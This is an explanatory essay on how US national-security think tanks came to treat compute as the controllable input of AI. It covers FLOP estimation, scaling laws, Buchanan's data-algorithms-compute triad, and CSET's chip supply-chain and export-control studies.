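# Compute as the governable input of AI in US national-security analysis, 2020 to 2023

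## What compute is, how it is counted, and who was studying it

In artificial intelligence, *compute* means the computing power used to train or run a system, and the chips that supply it. Between 2020 and 2023, analysts at several US national-security think tanks came to regard compute as the one ingredient of AI that a government could count, trace and withhold. They started from the political scientist Ben Buchanan's 2020 description of machine learning as a triad of data, algorithms and computing power. They first made recommendations about chip exports, and later about reporting large training runs. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made such reporting a legal duty for developers, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The meaning of that number and the reason for regulating it both depend on arithmetic that AI researchers had worked out a few years earlier.

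### What happens in a training run

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, with a fixed procedure for combining them. A new network's parameters are random, so its output is useless until a training run adjusts them. To train a language model, the developer splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and chips process the text by repeating the same cycle. In the forward pass, the chips calculate the network's prediction of the next token. They then compare the prediction with the actual next token. In the backward pass, they work out for every parameter whether raising or lowering it slightly would have improved the prediction, and then they adjust it in that direction.

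The cycle is simple, but training a large model repeats it over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips at once. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call training the most compute-intensive part of AI development. They explain that the amount of compute depends on the size and design of the network, the volume of data, how many times the developer reuses that data, and the training algorithm. Developers usually then refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. This later stage, called post-training, also uses compute, as does inference, which is running the finished model for users. Inference compute is counted separately, and the 2023 rules left it out of the total for a training run.

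### Counting the operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store numbers with a decimal point. A FLOP count is a total number of operations, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The two are easy to mix up, partly because engineers write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed. A slow cluster running for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one running for a month.

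Researchers often use a third unit, the petaflop/s-day, which combines speed and time. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) explains that a machine performing 10^15 operations per second for one day (86,400 seconds) completes 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

For language models there is a rule of thumb that needs only two facts about the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

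The 6 comes straight from the training cycle. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much again, which adds 4. OpenAI's researchers used this reckoning for GPT-3, the 2020 model whose fluent text brought large language models to wide notice. In an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) they give it 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so the sum is

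6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A machine running at a steady petaflop per second would have needed ten years.

The rule is an approximation. The GPT-3 calculation leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it typically takes less than 10% of the total compute. The choice of parameter count matters more for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token. *UberWeb* (2026), which calls the formula the standard approximation, counts only the active parameters. One model in its table, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, and at 17 trillion training tokens its compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give a figure thirty times too high. A model's size is also a poor measure of its training compute.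 Qwen3-4B, in the same table, has about 4 billion parameters, a fortieth of GPT-3's, but took more than twice as much compute because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

When a developer does not publish a model's parameter and token counts, an outsider can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the length of the run, and the share of that speed the chips achieved. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applies this method to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. If these ran at a third of their rated speed, the total is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, compared with 0.0054 from counting the operations directly. OpenAI says the two methods commonly agree this closely when both are available, though it aimed only to be right within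 a factor of two or three.

Today even the hardware is often secret. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps the most widely used public database of training compute, labels its entries "confident" if they should be within a factor of 3 of the true figure, "likely" if within a factor of 10 and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. For some undisclosed models, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores by comparing them with the scores of models whose compute it knows. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts performance, because the method assumes that it does. A developer with its own logs can calculate compute far more accurately, which is one reason for asking developers to report it.

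### Why analysts began to care

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI first published "AI and Compute", the analysis that made training compute a well-known measure. They estimated the compute behind well-known results from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that taught itself to play Go, and found that it had grown 300,000-fold. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records OpenAI's original figure of a doubling every 3.5 months (OpenAI's page now has 3.4) and its comparison with Moore's law, whose 18-month doubling would have produced only 12-fold growth. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast". Chips had improved, but the growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more of them in parallel and being willing to pay for it. In an addendum, OpenAI extended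 the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012.

Two choices in that analysis remained in use after its figures went out of date. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that progress in algorithms and data is hard to track, whereas compute is "unusually quantifiable". They also chose to track the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because they thought it most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. The 2023 reporting rule used the same measure for models.

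OpenAI's addendum to the 2018 analysis recommended funding academic researchers, whom rising costs might shut out. The analysis did not argue for controlling compute. Its sample included only results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and OpenAI attached a list of important work that had not. That list includes the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's estimate for another translation system of the period was nearly a thousand times higher.

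That pace did not hold. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, report that over a longer period of thirteen years, training compute grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling about every six months. This is still very fast, but much slower than doubling every 3.4 months.

Growth in compute matters only if it improves results, and in 2018 the evidence that it did consisted of examples. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured the relationship. The researchers, mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of error that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Loss fell as a power law in model size, amount of data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of the network's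 shape, such as its depth or width, hardly mattered within a wide range.

For compute, a power law has the form

loss ≈ (C₀ / C)^α

where C is the training compute and C₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. Its practical meaning is that multiplying compute by ten always cuts the loss by the same proportion, wherever one starts. If the first tenfold increase takes off a tenth, the next takes off a tenth of what remains. Returns diminish, and each further step costs ten times the last, but the curve is smooth enough for a developer to forecast the result of a run before paying for it.

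For people in government, the important point was that if error depends on compute in a regular way, they could use the size of a planned training run to predict something about the model before it existed. But Kaplan and colleagues measured error in predicting text, and neither they nor anyone else had a comparable law linking that error to abilities such as helping to build a weapon.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from DeepMind, corrected the 2020 finding by Kaplan and colleagues that the efficient way to use a fixed compute budget was to train a very large model on relatively little data. For a model of 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, it recommends 4.3 trillion tokens by one method of estimation and 12 trillion by another, compared with the 300 billion that GPT-3 received. With the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, a model of between 10 and 67 billion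 parameters would have been a better choice. Equal amounts of compute could therefore yield unequal models, depending on how well the developer divided the compute between model size and data. Compute remained the overall budget, but the number of parameters looked like an even worse measure than before.

### How large the runs have become

Epoch AI currently estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 and five times the threshold in the 2023 order. It also estimates that the run took 246 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Dividing the operations by the chip-hours gives roughly 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, a useful check that the total is consistent with the chips' speed. Epoch warns that its figures for Grok 4 rest largely on xAI's public statements,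 which are often vague.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 5 × 10^17 | OpenAI: count of operations and hardware time |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*: parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI: hardware and length of training |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI: parameters and tokens |
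| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI: company statements |

The leading developers publish so little that the "largest known" training run may not be the largest, and newer models do not always use more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes one such drop to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training a smaller model.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, who had led the scaling-laws work with Kaplan and went on to co-found Anthropic, made a rare disclosure about the compute behind Anthropic's models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that he said outsiders tend to overestimate this compute, and that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. The total includes post-training, according to a forum post by backslashN (2026),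 in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

### The institutions

Four organisations produced much of the work that carried these numbers from research papers into policy.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 to give policymakers technically informed analysis of AI and other new technologies. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided the founding grant of $55 million. Buchanan wrote his paper on the triad at CSET.

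RAND, which is far older, grew out of a research project that the US Army Air Forces set up with the Douglas Aircraft Company after the Second World War. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948, with a mission to improve policy through research. Federal agencies, above all the Department of Defense, pay for most of its work. Matheny became its president in 2022, and Open Philanthropy has since funded some of its AI research.

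Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, both former Pentagon officials, founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington in 2007 to develop defence and foreign policy that could win support from both parties. Foundations, companies (including defence contractors) and governments fund it. Open Philanthropy has paid for part of its AI programme.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the outlier, since it is neither American in origin nor a national-security think tank. It began as a group at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and became a separate nonprofit in 2021. It studies how societies can manage the arrival of advanced AI and trains people for that work, and its main funder has been Open Philanthropy. It also works closely with the industry. When GovAI researchers published their long paper on compute with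 Sastry and others in 2024, several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. Heim and colleagues raised the resulting worry about bias themselves, and called the suspicion "healthy". The four organisations also share Open Philanthropy as a funder, so their agreement about compute is not quite the same as four independent findings.

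## Buchanan's triad of data, algorithms and computing power

In CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, the August 2020 paper that sets out the triad at length, Buchanan wrote that computer scientists had long divided machine learning into data, algorithms and computing power. The Obama White House had also attributed recent progress to big data, better algorithms and more powerful computers in a 2016 report. Buchanan's contribution was to ask what a government could do about each of the three. He answered in Senate testimony in July 2019, in the CSET paper, and in a magazine essay published the same month as the paper. He used the same terms each time, but his answers differed.

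### From data to hardware

Three years before the CSET paper, Buchanan gave most weight to data. In *Machine Learning for Policymakers*, a primer for Harvard's Belfer Center, Buchanan and Miller (2017) credited the successes of machine learning to a mixture of algorithms, computers and data, but only data got a section on its importance. They relied on a 2001 experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who found that the amount of training data affected a program's accuracy more than the choice of learning method. A decent algorithm with plenty of data could therefore beat an excellent one with little. Buchanan and Miller's main recommendations did not concern chips; they recommended that governments encourage the sharing of useful data, look into bias in systems already in use, and support research and education.

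The case for hardware came from a different source, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018). Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, complained that most accounts of AI mentioned computing power only to note how much of it there now was. He thought that the kinds of chip available, and where companies made them, would help determine who controlled the technology. He concluded that hardware offers governments a point of control that software and data do not, because its production is more centralised, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation. The tools he named included export controls and trade policy. Buchanan made most of this argument to the Senate sixteen months later.

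Hwang also warned that the opportunity might not last. Researchers were working on one-shot learning, which trains a system on very few examples, and transfer learning, which applies knowledge from one task to another. Either could reduce the need for computing power, and worry about access to chips would give people a reason to pursue them. He expected compute to remain a key component of effective systems, but he wanted any policy based on that expectation to allow for the possibility that he was wrong.

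### Ruling out data and code

Buchanan testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 18 July 2019, when the Commerce Department was struggling with a task set by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export, and AI was one of the candidates. According to the official hearing record, *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020), the committee's chairman, Mike Crapo, thought Commerce was very unlikely to restrict all of AI and hoped Buchanan could explain why some aspects were more controllable than others. Eric Hirschhorn, who had run export controls at Commerce under President Obama, described the difficulty of writing regulations for a technology that nobody yet applies in specific ways, since a regulation has to specify what it covers.

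Buchanan (2019), in his written statement *Export Control Reform Implementation*, divided AI into data, algorithms and computing power, which made the problem of controlling it more manageable. He considered data first and argued that export controls would add little. Companies such as Google and Baidu owe much of their success in AI to the huge datasets they have gathered, so they already have a reason to keep those datasets private, and they have the means to do it. Where more protection is necessary, governments can classify their own data, and companies can use licences and contracts.

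Buchanan doubted that export controls would work on algorithms. AI researchers usually post their advances online, and he told the senators that several decades of experience showed that government attempts to control the export of computer code usually fail. He gave no example, but the best known is encryption software, which the US government tried to restrict in the 1990s while programmers published it anyway. He also doubted that a list of controlled items could keep up with a field that moves so fast. In writing, but not aloud, he left room for an exception covering the most powerful algorithms, though he was not confident that the existing system could handle even those.

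Buchanan saw more scope for controlling the third input, computing power, because computers are "tangible products that are easier to manage", including with export controls. Compute analysts later called computers excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold them from a chosen user, which is impossible with a published algorithm. Buchanan concluded that, to the degree export controls were relevant to managing AI at all, they would be controls on hardware, and probably on the machinery that makes specialised AI chips.

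This argument by elimination shows only that export law suits chips better than code. It does not show that restricting chips would achieve much, because the part of a technology that is easiest to regulate may not be the part that matters most. As evidence that compute was important, Buchanan relied on OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth. He said that with the same improvement, a phone battery that lasted one day in 2012 would last 800 years. The comparison does not establish how much worse the systems would have been with less compute.

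The treatment of data also came under some pressure at the hearing, when Crapo asked about the risk of a foreign adversary obtaining all of Google's consumer data. Buchanan agreed that the danger was real, since Chinese hackers had been targeting Google for almost a decade. In a written answer he added that firms outside the top tier of technology companies did not take security nearly seriously enough. Data therefore remained a security problem, but export controls, the favoured tool, could not solve it because they do not prevent theft.

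Buchanan wrote that any such controls would work only if the government acted together with allies, because a great deal of hardware engineering expertise is outside the United States. According to the Senate Banking Committee record, he qualified this with "in many cases" when he spoke, and said in a later written answer that controls are "most effective" when multilateral. Hirschhorn was blunter, quoting a remark he had once heard that unilateral controls are "like damming half a river". He predicted that China would buy its ordinary chips elsewhere if American companies stopped supplying them.

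People soon began repeating Buchanan's argument without some of its qualifications. In a written question after the hearing, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto summarised it as the belief that computing hardware was the only area for effective export control. She included the need to work with other countries but left out Buchanan's caution about how far export controls were relevant to AI at all. She also addressed the question to the wrong witness, the former Treasury official Nova Daly, who referred her back to Buchanan.

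### Which part matters most

The 2020 paper has a wider purpose than the testimony. Buchanan wrote it to give national-security officials a way to think about AI, and he offered a one-sentence definition that CSET repeats in its summary: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The definition separates machine learning from older programs, which followed rules supplied by people. An older spam filter looks for phrases that a programmer has listed. A machine-learning filter needs all three parts of the triad to learn what spam tends to look like from thousands of labelled messages.

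The CSET paper then matches policy levers to each part of the triad. Algorithms come from people, so the levers are policies that affect talent, such as education, recruitment and immigration. For data, they are rules on how organisations may gather, share and protect it. For computing power, they include export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. In the testimony, Buchanan had judged each part only by whether export controls could handle it, and data and algorithms had failed that test. The paper treats both as open to other kinds of policy.

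Buchanan called the ranking of data, algorithms and computing power an academic question, though an official with limited time and money would presumably want to know which to act on first. His position fits the way he describes machine learning, in which the three parts work together. He had already told the Senate that their relative importance varies from one kind of machine learning to another, while each remains critical in its own way. A government can also act on several parts at once, for example by giving visas to researchers while restricting chip exports.

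The paper gives the case for putting compute first, drawing on "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Looking back over seventy years of AI research, he described a pattern that he thought his colleagues had been slow to accept. Researchers build human knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then stalls, and a more general method that relies more on search or learning eventually overtakes their program because it can use the growing supply of cheap computation. The lesson is bitter because it makes much of the researchers' own insight seem unnecessary. Sutton found this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

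Sutton describes the 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess by IBM's Deep Blue as a victory for massive search over programs that tried to capture human understanding of the game. The CSET paper instead uses Deep Blue as an example of the older approach to AI, because it drew heavily on advice that grandmasters had supplied in advance. Both descriptions are accurate, since the machine searched enormous numbers of positions and judged them by criteria that experts had helped to write.

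The bitter lesson has two weaknesses as an argument for restricting chips. First, the methods that win in Sutton's history are algorithms, and someone had to invent the ones that improve with more computation. His essay therefore ranks general methods above specialised ones, but it does not rank compute above algorithms. Second, his explanation depends on computation becoming steadily cheaper for everyone. If it does, a country that cannot buy enough chips for a given system this year may be able to build it later with fewer or older ones. The lesson gives a government a reason to want more compute than its rivals, but little assurance that restricting their access will work for long.

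Buchanan raised a related doubt in the paper that set out the triad. He warned that controls on chips could spur the growth of a Chinese chip industry, since buyers who cannot get foreign chips have a strong reason to buy local ones.

### Compute as an advantage over China

He was much firmer that same month in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a *Foreign Affairs* article subtitled "Computing Power, Not Data, Is the Secret to Tech Dominance". Buchanan argued that policymakers focused on data and algorithms and treated compute as a boring commodity, even though data and algorithms mean little without the compute to back them up. He called advanced compute "a powerful point of leverage between nations", and cited the 300,000-fold increase and OpenAI's new GPT-3 as evidence of its importance.

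That last claim is true, but it is equally true of the other two parts, since compute is of little use without data to learn from or an algorithm to run. The more persuasive argument in the *Foreign Affairs* essay is about which countries hold each part. China's bureaucracy collects enormous amounts of data, and its technology companies had made notable progress with algorithms. In chips, the United States and its allies were well ahead, and three of them dominated the market for chipmaking machines. Even if all three parts of the triad mattered equally, China would be most exposed on compute.

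In his 2019 testimony, Buchanan singled out hardware because export law could handle it, but in the essay he did so mainly because the United States and its allies had the lead, a reason that holds only as long as they keep it. The same reason also appears in analysis that doesn't use the triad. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* credits China with advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and human capital, then turns to compute as one of the few remaining inputs.

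In the essay, Buchanan also conceded that controls might bring diminishing returns, and that China might find it easier to build its own industry without Western competition. He therefore suggested that limits on manufacturing equipment might be the most promising, because China was less likely to be able to develop that equipment alone. He also thought the time to act was probably running out, which gave readers a reason for urgency that the "academic question" in the CSET paper did not.

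Besides restrictions, Buchanan wanted more investment in research and development, and help for university researchers. Few if any of them could have afforded the compute used to train GPT-3. He feared that without access to compute, research would move to large companies and start-ups would struggle.

Buchanan took this view with him into the Biden White House in 2021. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, he traced it to the scaling-laws research of early 2020 and to GPT-3. The essay does not mention the scaling laws, but they are better evidence than the growth figures because they link compute to results. However, they also show gains from more data, and DeepMind found in 2022 that GPT-3 had been trained on too little text, a finding that made "not data" look overstated.

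### Talent, institutions and other omissions

The triad's most obvious omission is people. In 2018, Hwang had identified data and the small pool of people able to design effective systems as two barriers to entering machine learning. *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023), a book by a defence analyst at CNAS, lists data, computing power, talent and institutions. Talent more or less replaces algorithms in this list, which is close to Buchanan's treatment of talent as the lever for algorithms. The choice of word matters because a published algorithm is available to everybody, but the person who will write the next one lives in a particular country and may need a visa.

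Talent complicates the claim that compute is the only ingredient a government can control. Immigration law gives a government considerable influence over where researchers work, but this mainly helps it attract people. It has few ways to withhold what they already know. Hirschhorn told the Senate Banking Committee that export rules had long exempted fundamental research and ordinary university courses. Adding talent to the triad would give the United States another strength to build on, but compute would still be easier than talent to deny to a rival.

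Institutions are harder to fit into the triad because they are not an ingredient of a model. According to The Geneva Observer's *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre argues that the eventual leader in AI will be the country whose institutions best incorporate it into the economy, society and especially the armed forces. A critical reviewer, in *Book review*, found it odd to call the four items battlegrounds when they seemed to be resources. The objection is fair for data and chips, but less so for institutions, which determine what a country gets out of its resources.

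Writing for CSET a year after Buchanan, Daniels and Chang (2021) asked in *National Power After AI* how AI might change the ways in which nations create power and their motives for using it against one another. On that view, counting the inputs to today's models is only a start, since AI may alter which national resources matter. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe at least five races between the United States and China. These include races to innovate, to put AI to use in national-security organisations and in the wider economy, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world adopts. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan himself later distinguished three contests, over the best models, their spread around the world and their adoption by national-security agencies. He thought compute helped most in the first.

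These accounts are consistent with the triad as a description of how developers build a model, but they limit what a government can conclude from it. A government that wants to slow a rival's training of advanced systems can sensibly focus on computing power. However, a country that leads in chips could still fall behind in national power if its army and companies used its AI systems poorly.

The triad also treats computing power as a single item, although a working data centre needs land, permits and a great deal of electricity as well as chips. Janet Egan, who co-wrote a CNAS (2025) report, called compute "the most effective U.S. lever" for shaping AI around the world. The report nevertheless identified energy constraints and permitting delays as threats to American expansion, and chip smuggling as a threat to American controls. An export ban that keeps chips from a rival does not supply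 the electricity needed to run chips in the United States.

The triad also doesn't show how far one part can replace another, a question Hwang had already examined closely. His best example was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Earlier versions had needed records of human games, so computation had replaced data. He also described automated methods for designing neural networks, which use computation to do some of the work of scarce experts. He thought one-shot and transfer learning might reduce the need for compute, which would be substitution in the opposite direction. A country that cannot buy chips has an unusually strong incentive to find substitutes for compute, and the better it succeeds, the less effective chip controls will be.

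The triad's last omission is the trained model itself. Anyone who obtains a model's parameters can run it without paying to train it again. In his 2019 statement, Buchanan cited OpenAI's decision not to publish a powerful system for generating realistic fake text as an exceptional case of researchers withholding an algorithm. The system was GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3. OpenAI had already described how it worked, and was withholding the full trained model rather than the algorithm. It released that model in November 2019, less than four months after the hearing. After that, chip controls could not have kept GPT-2 from anyone with a computer able to run it.

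## Why chips looked controllable: CSET's supply-chain studies of 2020 and 2021

When Buchanan told the Senate in July 2019 that hardware was easier to control than data or code, he said little about who made it. Over the next eighteen months, researchers at CSET identified the companies that could perform each step in making an advanced chip, and the countries those companies came from. Their figures supported the claim that compute is excludable. The researchers were also more specific than Buchanan in what they recommended, advising that the machines that make chips be restricted before the chips themselves.

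### Machines before chips

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, CSET's Carrick Flynn (2020) reviewed what the Commerce Department might want to control and advised against restricting general-purpose software, untrained algorithms and most datasets. By general-purpose software he meant the free libraries that American companies publish for building AI systems, which he compared to a machine shop that makes specialised tools. Companies give these libraries away because outside programmers improve the code for free and new recruits already know how to use it. They want the libraries copied as widely as possible, so they have no reason to help enforce an export rule, unlike most software firms, which fight piracy. Flynn expected such a rule to alienate AI researchers and companies without stopping the software from spreading.

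Flynn thought software built for a particular use, trained algorithms and militarily sensitive data were worth controlling, but he believed existing rules on weapons and surveillance equipment already covered them. This part of his advice soon became outdated because he assumed that a trained system could do only one narrow task, learned from a huge set of examples labelled by people. GPT-3, which OpenAI described a few months later, had learned from ordinary text and could do many tasks. A rule aimed at software specially designed for surveillance does not obviously cover a model like that.

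Flynn's priority was chipmaking equipment. American companies had 47% of the world market, Japanese companies 30% and Dutch companies 17%, with most of the rest in South Korea and Germany. The most advanced machines cost $116 million each, and their only manufacturer built a few dozen a year and could not keep up with orders. Flynn thought that China would struggle to copy them, and that machines so large and rare would be hard to steal or smuggle.

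He advised against broad new controls on finished chips until controls on equipment were in place. His evidence was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. By his account, US export controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, so China used a processor of its own design, possibly made with imported equipment. The TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years. Chinese chip designers gained experience, as well as hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

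The example shows only that China had found a substitute processor for one important machine, and a state-funded supercomputer can use a processor that few other customers would choose. Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, found that Chinese processors had few civilian buyers and that large Chinese businesses still imported 95% of the central processors they used.

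### What an older chip costs

Withholding advanced chips achieves little if older or more ordinary ones can do the same work. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann addressed this problem in CSET's *AI Chips* (April 2020). A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, carries out many kinds of instruction, largely one after another. AI training mostly repeats the same simple calculations on enormous quantities of numbers, and few of these calculations depend on the results of others. An AI chip therefore performs many of them at once. It also uses less precise numbers, which need fewer transistors, and gets data from memory faster.

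Developers mostly train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images. Other chips, called ASICs, are designed for AI from the start. Khan and Mann estimated that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs. They calculated that a thousandfold advantage equals 26 years of improvement in CPUs, which implies that CPU efficiency doubles about every 2.6 years.

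The age of the manufacturing process also matters. The industry calls each generation a node and labels it in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area, and smaller transistors use less electricity. Khan (2020) estimated in a short companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, that chips from the newest nodes, which he defined as 16 nm and below, were at least 10 times more cost-effective than older ones over a three-year life. Specialised design added a further factor of 10 to 1,000 for training, so together they made a state-of-the-art AI chip 100 to 10,000 times more cost-effective. Only 8.5% of the world's chip factory capacity could make such chips.

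The larger figures have little bearing on export controls, because a country cut off from the newest factories can still design specialised AI chips and make them on an older process. The relevant penalty is the added cost of using chips made on that older process, which Khan (2021) estimated for several cut-offs in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. If controls denied China everything at 16 nm and below, the best chips it could still get would cost 5 times as much to use as 5 nm chips. The multiple would be 13 for a cut-off at 28 nm, 25 for one at 45 nm, and less than 2 for one at 5 nm.

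A determined government could pay these extra costs for a few military systems, but hardly for a whole economy. Training compute was doubling about every six months, so a fivefold cost penalty would put a laboratory with a fixed budget about fourteen months behind. The penalty grows as chips elsewhere improve, provided the controls hold.

### Who makes what

Making an advanced chip begins with design software, because engineers cannot place billions of transistors by hand. American companies sold 96% of this software, known as electronic design automation, and four of them, Synopsys, Cadence, Mentor Graphics and Ansys, together had 90% of the market. Designers also license ready-made sections of a chip, called core IP. American companies supplied 52% of these and European companies 43%, with nearly all of that 43% coming from Arm in Britain.

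The next step is designing the chip. Khan and colleagues found that two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, held 73% and 27% of the market for standalone GPUs. China's only significant GPU company, Jingjia Micro, had sales of $36 million in 2019 and was still using the 28 nm node. The field was more open for ASICs, which can be easier to design. Google and Cerebras designed them in the United States and Graphcore in Britain. Huawei's Ascend 910 was competitive with the leading products, but Huawei relied on Arm's IP and on a Taiwanese factory to make the chip.

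A factory, or fab, builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. Machines deposit a film of material and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, and other machines etch the pattern into the film. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers. Finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nm. ASML and Nikon of Japan make the next best kind, argon fluoride immersion machines, which use light at 193 nm. China made neither kind. Mass production at the 5 nm node requires EUV, while nodes from 28 to 7 nm require at least immersion machines.

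Apart from lithography, American companies were strong in most chipmaking equipment, such as the machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers, and they had 44% of the overall market for chipmaking tools. Khan and Flynn (2020) reported that equipment accounts for as much as 80% of the cost of building a fab, which helps explain why CSET's researchers kept returning to equipment.

TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel controlled virtually all the fab capacity for logic chips (the kind that performs calculations) at 10 nm and below. China's most advanced chipmaker, SMIC, had reached 14 nm but had only 0.2% of world capacity at 16 nm and below. The United States was also exposed, because Intel mostly made its own designs, which left Nvidia and AMD dependent on factories in Asia, and only 10% of the world's fab capacity was in the United States.

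| Step | Leading suppliers | Market share by company headquarters | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Four US companies with 90% | US 96%, Japan 3% | under 1% |
| Core IP | Arm and several US companies | US 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
| Standalone GPU design | Nvidia, AMD | US nearly 100% | under 1% |
| Chipmaking tools, all kinds | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA | US 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
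| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands 100% | none |
| Immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands and Japan 100% | none |
| Logic chips at 10 nm and below | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea and US, virtually all | none |

The figures are CSET's, mostly for 2019. They leave out the last step, the data centre, where thousands of finished chips work together. Khan did not count cloud companies, and recommended that the United States find out which countries sold large amounts of cloud computing. He saw that the cloud could undermine the rest of the scheme, because a Chinese organisation could set up a shell company in the United States and rent chips that it was not allowed to import. He proposed a know-your-customer rule requiring cloud companies to check the identity and purposes of anyone buying above a certain amount.

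### From few suppliers to effective control

The table shows that a handful of governments could cut China off if they acted together, but not that they would, or that China would be unable to get round them. A large market share does not always give a country reliable control. America has 96% of the market for design software, but *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, from CSET's data project ETO, points out that design software and IP are easier to transfer than physical equipment. Khan also worried about piracy, and treated controls on software for Chinese chip designers as a fallback.

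Some doubts predated the studies. A month after Buchanan's testimony, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* that export controls suited the Cold War better than an industry run by global companies. The United States had a clear monopoly on few components of AI, they wrote, and its allies might not adopt matching rules. They also said that the American share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999 after Congress tightened controls. But they dated the law to 1999, so it can hardly explain most of the fall.

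Even these sceptics made an exception for the equipment and expertise needed to design and produce AI chips, because a small number of democracies still had an edge there. Their agreement lends CSET's view some support, but the two groups were in contact. Leung and colleagues thanked Flynn for his comments on their article, and six months later he thanked Leung for hers on his paper.

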